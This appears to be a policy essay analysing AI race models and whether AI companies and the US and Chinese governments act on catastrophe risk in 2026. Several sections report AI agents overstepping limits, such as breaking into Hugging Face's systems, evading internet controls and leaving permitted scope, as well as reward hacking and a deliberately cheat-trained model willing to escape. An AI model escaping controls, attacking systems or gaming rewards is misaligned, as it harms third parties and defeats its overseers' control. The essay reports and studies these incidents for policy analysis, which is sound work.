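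The danger depends only on the leader's position, so a follower doesn't increase it by catching up. In the pattern that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the follower always races. The leader goes a certain distance past the safety line, then stops until either safety research or the follower catches up. A racing follower, which is a threat in Subversion, can be harmless here while it is behind the leader. It becomes a threat only when it draws level, because then both firms have to hold back.

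Whether level firms race or keep pace with safety research depends on the risk. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, so profits grow by 5% a year if both keep pace with it. Starting from the safety line, pacing is worth more than racing if racing brings an effective risk of disaster above 5% a year (own arithmetic). Only racing is stable at low risk, both patterns are stable at intermediate risk, and only pacing is stable at high risk. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier, but in one version of the model a race can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

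Fudenberg and Koh's results contradict Tan's conclusion that a shared catastrophe restrains nobody, mainly because no single deployment ends the contest in their model. A firm that pauses can keep earning, can start again later, and benefits from its rival's wish to avoid a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The results fit companies selling competing products better, because a government that expects a sudden and permanent defeat would not count on a chance to catch up.

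Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model to firms whose internal systems are more advanced than the ones they have released. The longer the delay before release, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival can respond, and the more tempting it is to break a shared pace. Openness can therefore help stop firms from secretly racing ahead, even where it increases the pressure between close rivals.

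The laggard's hostility also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of state rivalry from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of this work as finding that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

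### Believing oneself the safer contender

So far, the contenders have agreed about how safe each system would be. The saviour premium that Tan describes arises when a contender thinks that its rival's victory would be more likely to end in catastrophe than its own. When the loser gets nothing, going first beats being beaten by:

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Here π_self and π_rival are the chances that each system is aligned, and the last term is the premium. The premium makes the decision depend on the size of the catastrophe again, and it pushes the side that seems safer towards racing.

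In the earlier example, with D at 1,000 and equally safe systems, the preemption threshold was 12.5. If a contender thinks its own system is 80% likely to be aligned and its rival's only 79%, the threshold falls to zero, so a one-point difference justifies deploying a system that brings no benefit. If D is 10,000, a tenth of a point is enough. Contenders who fear catastrophe most can therefore be the quickest to act on a small difference in safety that they probably could not measure.

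The premium can also work in the other direction. With V at 100 and D at 1,000, a contender who thought its rival's system was more than 7 percentage points safer than its own would do better to let the rival win, if it had nothing else to fear from the rival's victory (own arithmetic). Few contenders seem likely to believe that a competitor's system is that much safer.

One reply is that the two sides cannot both be the safer one. Suppose that each system is 80% likely to be aligned, and that each side estimates its own correctly but puts its rival's at 75%. Each believes that going first would cut the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 20%. The risk is actually 20% whoever goes first, so both are rushing to avoid an extra risk that does not exist.

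If two contenders each believe they are the safer one, one of them must be wrong, but that does not show which. The reply therefore does not settle the matter for a contender who really is safer. Still, a contender who knows its rival is equally confident should trust its own comparison less. An independent body that tested both systems in the same way could help, but only if both sides accepted its results.

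Rushing can also erase a contender's safety advantage. On Tan's learning curve, a contender with an 80% chance of building an aligned system after a full programme of safety research would have a 75% chance, the same as its rival, if it cut the programme by 14% to finish first (own arithmetic). A company or country that says it must lead in order to be safe has to show that it would still be safer than its rival after whatever it did to get the lead.

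Tan's formula for the premium also assumes that the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival deploys with probability r, the expected loss from catastrophe is r(1 − π_rival)D for a contender that holds back and (1 − π_self)D for one that deploys. Fear of catastrophe therefore speeds up a contender only when r is greater than its own risk divided by its rival's. If its own risk is 20% and its rival's is 25%, r must be above 80%. At an r of 0.7, a contender with V at 100 would deploy if D were 1,000 and hold back if D were 10,000 (own arithmetic). The larger catastrophe makes it more cautious, even though it thinks its own system is safer.

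### When only one side believes in the risk

Rivals such as Washington and Beijing may also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, or whether one could happen at all. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and leave different beliefs for later work, but their formulas can show the effects of such a disagreement.

Suppose that two states are level, with W at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1. One of them, the sceptic, puts C at 1, which is below 1.6, so it races whatever the other does. The other state, the believer, must then either race or pause alone. If it puts C at 5, it races, because pausing alone makes sense only above 8.9. If it puts C at 10, it pauses, but the sceptic then wins 82% of the time and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%. In the basic RAND model, restraint is never worthwhile without some trust.

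The believer's restraint has more effect if it is ahead. This table shows what happens when the believer pauses and the sceptic races (own arithmetic):

| Believer's position | C above which it pauses alone | Its chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 behind | 13.4 | 8% | 13.9% |
| Level | 8.9 | 18% | 12.3% |
| 0.1 ahead | 4.3 | 38% | 9.3% |
| 0.2 ahead | 1.4 | 62% | 5.7% |
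| 0.3 ahead | Any C | 82% | 2.7% |

These figures support Aschenbrenner's claim that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for safety. They don't show how a believer could get such a lead without first racing for it. Racing would make the sceptic more likely to race too, and would run the risk that the believer wants to avoid.

A sceptic with a comfortable lead is less of a problem than one that is level or slightly behind. If the sceptic is 0.2 ahead and the believer pauses, the sceptic wins 88% of the time without racing. Racing would raise that to 97%, which is not worth a 15% risk even to a state that puts C at 1. A believer that puts C at 5 would pause too if it trusted the sceptic to do so. Two states that disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore both pause, if the less worried one is far enough ahead to feel secure.

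This works only if the sceptic accepts that racing is risky but thinks the catastrophe would be less bad. If it puts the risk below about 5% (own arithmetic), it races even with that lead, because it sees little danger in the extra speed. In most disputes about AI, sceptics doubt the probability at least as much as the severity, so sceptics who doubt the probability are probably more common. Evidence about how often systems escape control would matter more to them than arguments about how bad the result would be.

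A believer who cannot convince the sceptic of the danger can still reduce what the sceptic loses by coming second. When the two states are level and the sceptic puts C at 1, the sceptic becomes willing to join a pause once the winner's advantage falls from 1 to about 0.77 (own arithmetic). The believer could lower the advantage this far by sharing some of the benefits or credibly promising not to use a victory against the loser. Each side would still have to trust the other to pause, and the sceptic might suspect that the believer's warnings were a trick to slow it down.

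## Judging whether AI companies count the risk

A sceptic who hears a rival's warnings has to guess whether the rival means them, and anyone watching the AI companies has the same problem. Warnings are easy to give, and they can even help the company that gives them, because a system that frightens its makers also sounds like a powerful product.

A company's warnings about misalignment risk are more convincing when, because of that risk, it gives up something it wants, such as time, revenue or a product launch.

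A company's response to a possible delay can reveal a lot about whether it counts the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, in the notation used so far, that a company has a 40% chance of finishing first, V is 10, D is 90, L is zero and every company runs a 10% risk of losing control. A delay for safety work would lower the company's chance of finishing first to 35%. The delay is worthwhile if it cuts the company's own risk by more than about 1.3 percentage points. A company that ignored the catastrophe, and so set D at zero, would need a cut of about 12.9 points, which is more than the whole risk, so it would never accept the delay (own arithmetic).

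If the delay lowered the company's chance of winning by only 2 points, even a company that ignored D would accept it for a 4.7-point cut in misalignment risk. Accepting a delay with such a small loss is therefore much weaker evidence that a company counts D than accepting one with a large loss.

A company may also slow down for reasons unrelated to the risk of losing control of a very powerful system. It may fear lawsuits, want to look responsible to customers, hope to shape regulation, or be about to go public.

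### What the heads of companies have said

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. Signing committed them to nothing, and their companies went on to build far more capable models. Elon Musk had signed a letter that March asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in July he launched his own AI company, xAI.

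Some leaders have given figures for the risk. Musk said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was "about 10% or 20% or something like that". In September 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that the risk was "definitely non-zero", but did not give a number. Altman has usually described the danger without a figure. In January 2023, for example, he called the worst case "lights out for all of us".

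These answers do not all describe the same event. Musk was talking about extinction, while Amodei's phrase could also cover terrorists using AI or mass unemployment. If 25% were Amodei's estimate of q, it would make sense to build AI without competitors only if he thought the catastrophe was less than three times as bad as the prize was good. He could reply that other companies would build it anyway.

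In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", and argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small". If so, a careful developer can remove most of the discount, and an alarming forecast for the whole industry is weak evidence of how much the forecaster values winning. A careful developer may even want to win because it thinks its rivals are less careful, as in Tan's saviour premium.

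The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find that out. The complaint seems fair. Any developer that trusts its own care this much can accept a high estimate of misalignment risk for everyone else and keep building.

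Amodei's more specific warnings are better evidence of what he believes. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) reported in January that he saw a "real danger" of damage to civilisation, a claim that is hard to prove wrong. In September he worried that a group of misaligned AI agents could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People will be able to check by September 2027 whether AI has become that capable, and Amodei will lose some credibility if it has not.

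In an August 2026 essay quoted by the newsletter Platformer, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he did not understand why people who expect AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future". Platformer pointed out that the policies he recommended matched Meta's commercial interests. His question is still a good one, though people may rush to build a future they fear if they expect somebody else to build it first.

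### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work on their most advanced systems in 2026. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, which developers run in "environments", which are practice tasks with scored results.

| What stopped | How long | What resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to its training environments (April) | About a month | Flawed environments returned once staff had fixed them |
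| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for release (after the July attack) | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run itself, though some smaller experiments stayed on hold |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments (summer) | Several weeks | Most training, though some high-risk environments stayed on hold |
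| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models (summer) | Over by 31 August | Testing, under new rules for the testers |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models (September) | No end date announced | OpenAI made a restart depend on added safeguards |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model (November) | At least six weeks | Due to start in January 2027 |

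### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running code, or using tools that could reach the internet, in its research computing clusters. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for slowing down, which is that Astra, a model the company was about to release, might be able to attack well-protected computer systems without human help.

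OpenAI wrote that its new security rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that experts thought investigating the attack had used $4 million to $15 million of computing. That is a small sum for a company that had just trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips, so the lost time and the continuing cost of monitoring probably matter more.

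The delay to Astra was short. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models over cybersecurity. OpenAI released Astra 27 days later, on 3 September. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

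The extra weeks may still have been useful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests designed to get round safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they do not show how much of the improvement came from the delay.

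Concern about losing control of AI could explain the August pause, but so could the wish to avoid lawsuits and trouble with regulators, which any company would have after its software attacked another business. Altman gave a broader reason. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if it felt "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Several people responsible for safety, including the head of safety systems, had recently left the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Their departures do not show that OpenAI cared less about the danger, but they make Altman's explanation harder to accept on trust.

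The new safeguards did not prevent another escape. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet controls and questioned an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI paused training, evaluation and most tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests.

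Shelving a release is the most costly of OpenAI's decisions, since the company gives up sales as well as time. In November OpenAI said that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Ordinary caution could also explain the shelved release. Business customers would not want an agent that accessed systems without permission, so the model might have been hard to sell even if nobody at OpenAI worried about human extinction.

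### Anthropic's policy and its pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Semafor reported that under the new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The condition makes sense in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a clear leader loses far less by pausing alone than a company level with its rivals does. But developers have the most reason to cut corners in a close race, so the promise lapses when it would be most useful, and it may lapse most of the time. In November, Amodei said the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news coverage and social media reactions.

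Anthropic slowed some of its work without any such promise. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, because staff were producing them faster than its checks could handle. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Many of the problems allowed "reward hacking", in which a model earns its reward by cheating at the task.

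To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model was willing to break out of its enclosure and attack other companies' systems. The production models that Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations did not behave as badly. This is good evidence that the April clean-up reduced a real danger, but the clean-up would also have had commercial value, because customers do not want software that cheats at its work.

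Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, and stopped developing most new features. Most teams had returned to their normal work by early summer. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during outside tests. It paused those tests and some of its reinforcement learning. In a later assessment, it admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

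OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to look for these incidents. One company's accident can therefore make another more careful, at least enough to search its own records.

The delay to Anthropic's next model is the most interesting case because no accident prompted it. In November the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from that month to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one caused the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of the 6-to-12-month lead that he thinks American companies hold over Chinese ones (own arithmetic).

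Anthropic could have had other motives for the delay. It began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and Amodei announced the delay in an essay 11 days later. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of the industry, notes that nobody outside the company can check either the original date or the new one. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence about how investors saw the delay, because the company also joined major stock indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

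Anthropic had already listed the delay among the risks to investors in its October prospectus. This disclosure makes the delay more believable, though Tech Trenches treats it as a sign that the company was using the same fact to promote itself twice. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal action, and telling them that it might fall behind competitors is an odd way to promote its shares. According to the prospectus, the delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft. Theft would endanger other people, but Anthropic would also lose its most valuable property, so it had a private reason to wait.

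Anthropic may have lost more from an earlier delay. Tech Trenches reports that the company held back a model called Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

### Asking everyone to slow down

In addition to their own pauses, people in the industry called for a shared one. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter that asked for more coordination on the speed of development. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement) and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do.

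He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Zuckerberg, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV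 Bharat reported.

In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, sounded more worried than his employer. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that people could hardly keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or over a system a thousand times smarter than they are. He called for the whole industry to leave its "default path". He also said that Meta had delayed Muse "for months". If so, Meta, whose head saw no need for a general slowdown, held back a model for longer than OpenAI held back Astra. So the length of a delay is a poor guide to how much a company's leaders fear losing control.

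On 30 November OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for restrictions on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but said companies must keep building smarter AI. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Tech Trenches objects that the proposal has no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

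Amodei's second essay was more specific. Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He also wanted Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Critics thought this far too little. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's rule would then add at most 84 days, and the proposed law 12 to 18 months (own arithmetic).

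In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

A company gives up much less by calling for a shared slowdown than by slowing down alone, and the call can help whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his first proposal. A general slowdown could preserve that lead, and smaller competitors would find the cost of testing and waiting harder to bear. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic had been promoting a bill in Washington under which a court could halt a model only if it was about to cause over $1 billion in losses or kill or badly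 hurt over 50 people. If that account is right, the company asked for less in private than Amodei did in public.

Outside evaluators are a more convincing part of the proposal, because they can report things a company would prefer to hide. But thezvi says neither company has yet given them the full access employees have.

### Three explanations for the same behaviour

The heads of these companies may not really believe in the danger. OpenAI's quick launch of Astra fits this possibility, as do the products Anthropic kept releasing between Amodei's essays. The pauses do not rule it out, because each dealt with a harm that a company could survive, such as a cyberattack, a lawsuit or stolen weights. A leader who thought human extinction was impossible might have made the same decisions.

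This explanation fits the November delay less well. Anthropic had suffered no new accident, and it delayed even though Google had released four Gemini 4 models since the middle of October, according to Freedom Bunker. A company that expected nothing worse than theft might still have waited, but it would have had less reason to add a rule about recursive self-improvement, because such a rule does not prevent theft.

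Leaders may instead believe in the danger but expect rivals to go ahead whatever they do. This is why the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model race at an expected loss. Anthropic's February policy closely fits this explanation, because the company's willingness to pause depends on its rivals' position as well as on the danger. So does Amodei's argument that stopping is "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first. OpenAI has said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards, which means it does not know r, the chance that a rival would deploy if OpenAI held back.

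If these leaders were certain that their rivals would go ahead, however, they would have little reason to delay except to avoid losses of their own. They delayed by weeks or a few months, perhaps because they think that a short pause will not lose them the race, or that their example will influence others. Amodei makes the second claim explicitly. He writes that when job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, rivals become more interested in that practice "almost without fail". His only evidence is his own experience of recruiting, but OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators is consistent with his claim.

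Most of the record suggests that companies count part of the risk, mainly when the danger is visible and the loss would be their own. OpenAI's pauses followed attacks and escapes by its own agents, and Anthropic's summer pauses followed break-ins by its own models. Both companies resumed most of the work within weeks, after repairing the faults these incidents had exposed. This is the behaviour to expect from a contender that counts the private part of a catastrophe and lets the shared part cancel out. Amodei seems to recognise the pattern, since he urged every leading company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

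Anthropic's April freeze and November delay fit this explanation only in part, because no outside accident came first. They suggest that the company sometimes acts on dangers it expects as well as on those it has already met. It is still unclear how far Anthropic will go, because a six-week delay is unlikely to make it lose the race. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if the safety work is unfinished in January. A long extension while Google and OpenAI kept releasing models, with outside evaluators confirming the dates, would be far better evidence that Anthropic counts the shared loss than anything an AI company did in 2026.

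## Judging whether governments count the risk

A company that refuses to slow down can blame its competitors. A government can blame only developers abroad, because it can make every developer on its territory slow down together. Governments issue warnings and promises as freely as companies do, so, as with companies, the useful evidence is what they give up.

A government that counted the risk of losing control might accept a limit that reduced its growth or military strength. It might forbid its own agencies to use a model that failed a safety test, however useful the model was. It might also give its rival something valuable that made both of them safer.

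Sharing safety research is the easiest concession to interpret. Suppose a government thinks its rival has a 40% chance of finishing first, and that sharing would cut the rival's risk of losing control from 20% to 15%. If D is 90, sharing reduces the government's expected loss by 1.8. It also makes the rival more likely to win safely, which adds 0.2 to the expected loss if L is 10. Sharing is worthwhile whenever D is larger than L, unless it also speeds the rival up (own arithmetic). Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government that keeps all its safety research to itself may doubt the danger, or may fear the rival's victory as much as a catastrophe.

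### Doubting the danger or feeling trapped by it

One government can race because it thinks the danger is tiny, while another races just as hard because it thinks the danger is serious but expects its rival to go ahead anyway. The table compares two levels of trust in the rival, using the earlier example in which restraint means that nobody builds, with V and L at 10 and D at 90 (own arithmetic).

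| | Trust of 30% | Trust of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubting government (q = 2%) | Builds: 1.1 against −8.1 for holding back | Builds: 7.0 against −1.2 |
| Trapped government (q = 20%) | Builds: −15.6 against −18.2 | Holds back: −2.6 against −10.8 |

When trust is low, outsiders cannot tell a government that doubts the risk from one that accepts it but feels trapped in the race. Better evidence about AI could change only the doubting government's mind, and proof of a rival's restraint could change only the trapped government's.

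Their public statements should differ too. A trapped government has a reason to state the conditions under which it would stop, because it wants its rival to meet them. It might keep quiet to protect its bargaining position, but it gains little by denying the danger.

### What Washington has said

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also treated AI as a race to win, and the administration promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". Rendall and colleagues find that the administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned, and they note that a cost-cutting drive in early 2025 targeted most federal employees working on AI, including those working on safety.

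Their verdict is slightly too harsh on the Action Plan, which recommends research into understanding and controlling AI systems. But funding research is a weak test of whether a government counts the risk, because it does not require anyone to slow down.

In mid-September 2026, while Amodei was calling for slower development, President Donald Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Taken literally, the slogan implies that q is zero, because it leaves no possibility that a country could win the race and then lose control.

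On 20 November, the day after meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump announced at a press conference that the two countries would adopt some "joint guardrails". He also repeated that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, The Epoch Times). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for all AI.

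Trump told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Suppose the rules cost $2 trillion and lowered the probability of a catastrophe by one percentage point. They would be worth having if the catastrophe would cost more than $200 trillion, which is less than two years of the world's economic output (own arithmetic). Human extinction would cost far more. Trump may have doubted that such rules would lower the risk, but a president who took a 10% chance of extinction seriously would be unlikely to rule out that cost in advance.

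Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, argued more fully on CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" because Chinese models are dangerous and American frontier laboratories provide the best defence against them. He added that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". That was wrong, because OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The mistake shows that Bessent counted the harm a rival's AI might do but left out the harm an American system might do by escaping its makers.

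Trump has hinted at least once at doubts about superintelligence. The full title of the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes him as saying of it, "It may be too super." A joke like this is weak evidence, but it counts somewhat against the view that he sees no danger at all.

On the whole, the administration looks more like a doubting government than a trapped one. It has rarely said that it would stop if China did, and its officials describe the lead as good in itself. Rendall and colleagues note that it repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, which suggests that, despite its slogans, it has not always acted as if it were in a race. A government that expected a Chinese victory to end American independence would not let China buy the means to achieve it. On 16 November, however, the Commerce Department tightened the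 rules again, this time including overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Some members of Congress count the risk. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton's warnings in the same week. Neither sets policy, and two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, one meant to preserve human accountability in military AI, had not passed by late November.

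### What the September accord requires

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety agreement at the White House. Most reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) calls it the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

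None of these measures limits what a company may build or how fast. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". An outside auditor could still embarrass a company that broke its word, which matters to companies preparing to sell shares. But the government gave up nothing by signing and gained no power to stop a dangerous project.

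On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. Regulators had 60 days to write a legal definition, as part of an attempt to bring state rules under federal oversight. The new name makes American statements easy to misread. A White House document about the risks of super intelligence may sound like a warning about machines far more capable than people, but the term also covers ordinary chatbots.

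### What Beijing has said

Chinese officials have written about losing control of AI more directly than the White House has. The 2025 edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's cyberspace regulator updates every year, warned of sudden leaps in intelligence. Mint quotes its warning that AI might seek external power and "pose risks of competing with humanity for control". The 2026 update, published on 14 September, added that AI was increasingly capable of deception.

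Xi told a national AI conference in July 2026 that people should keep AI under human control at all times. He then opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which Mint interprets as a complaint about American chip controls. His remarks don't show how likely he thinks a loss of control is, and he was also asking for something that would help China catch up.

Official Chinese writing also uses the danger to criticise the United States. After the Hugging Face attack, the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published 钟 (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI slips out of control?"). The article compared OpenAI's agents to a student who climbs out of an exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. It reported that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, and it blamed the incident on America's market-led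 approach. It also insisted on governing AI faster and never refusing to develop it.

The journal went further on 16 November. According to jacquesthibs, it warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", while the stricter reading implies AI that rapidly improves itself.

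Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read the article as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. Both readings can be partly right. The Party's theory journal is unlikely to print a warning about human survival that Party leaders would find unacceptable, but printing one does not commit the state to anything, and this article did not call for slower development.

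The *Qiushi* article is less surprising because the cyberspace regulator's framework had already described AI that competes with humanity for control. *Qiushi* was repeating a fear that officials had put in writing in 2025. The idea had also reached the Party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, which published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is watching superintelligent AI") (彭 and 曾, 2026) in January 2026. Zeng Yi, who co-wrote it, runs a research institute on AI safety and governance in Beijing.

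Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) describes an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a day after Amodei's call for slower development. Chen was most worried that enemies might use AI to spread rumours, steal state secrets and attack computer systems. He also warned that countries with a lead in AI might use it to "monopolize" industry standards. These are mostly parts of L, the loss from a rival's win, and a minister who worries mainly about L has a reason to speed up.

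China has long restricted its own AI developers. The rules Mint describes make chatbots repeat the Party's positions and avoid disturbing social stability. They show that Beijing will burden its companies for political control, but not whether it would do the same to prevent a loss of control over AI.

### Whether China expects superintelligence

The argument that misalignment risk reduces the value of winning assumes that a contender thinks there is a prize to win. If Chinese leaders do not expect superintelligence, they may stay out of a race for it without having considered misalignment risk.

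Mint reports that some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories regard an AI apocalypse as a distant, first-world problem and believe they trail American laboratories by months or more. Zilan Qian, then a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, told the newspaper that people in American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is further along. If so, the trailing side may recognize reasons to slow down later than the leader.

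Views in Chinese AI laboratories seem to be changing. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they expect AI to match people but do not yet expect it to far surpass them. If this is right, it would explain why they talk about self-improvement without much alarm.

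Rendall and colleagues argue that, so far, only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that US-associated actors had almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese dash for lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues add that some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be deliberately inflating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which has a commercial interest in lighter rules.

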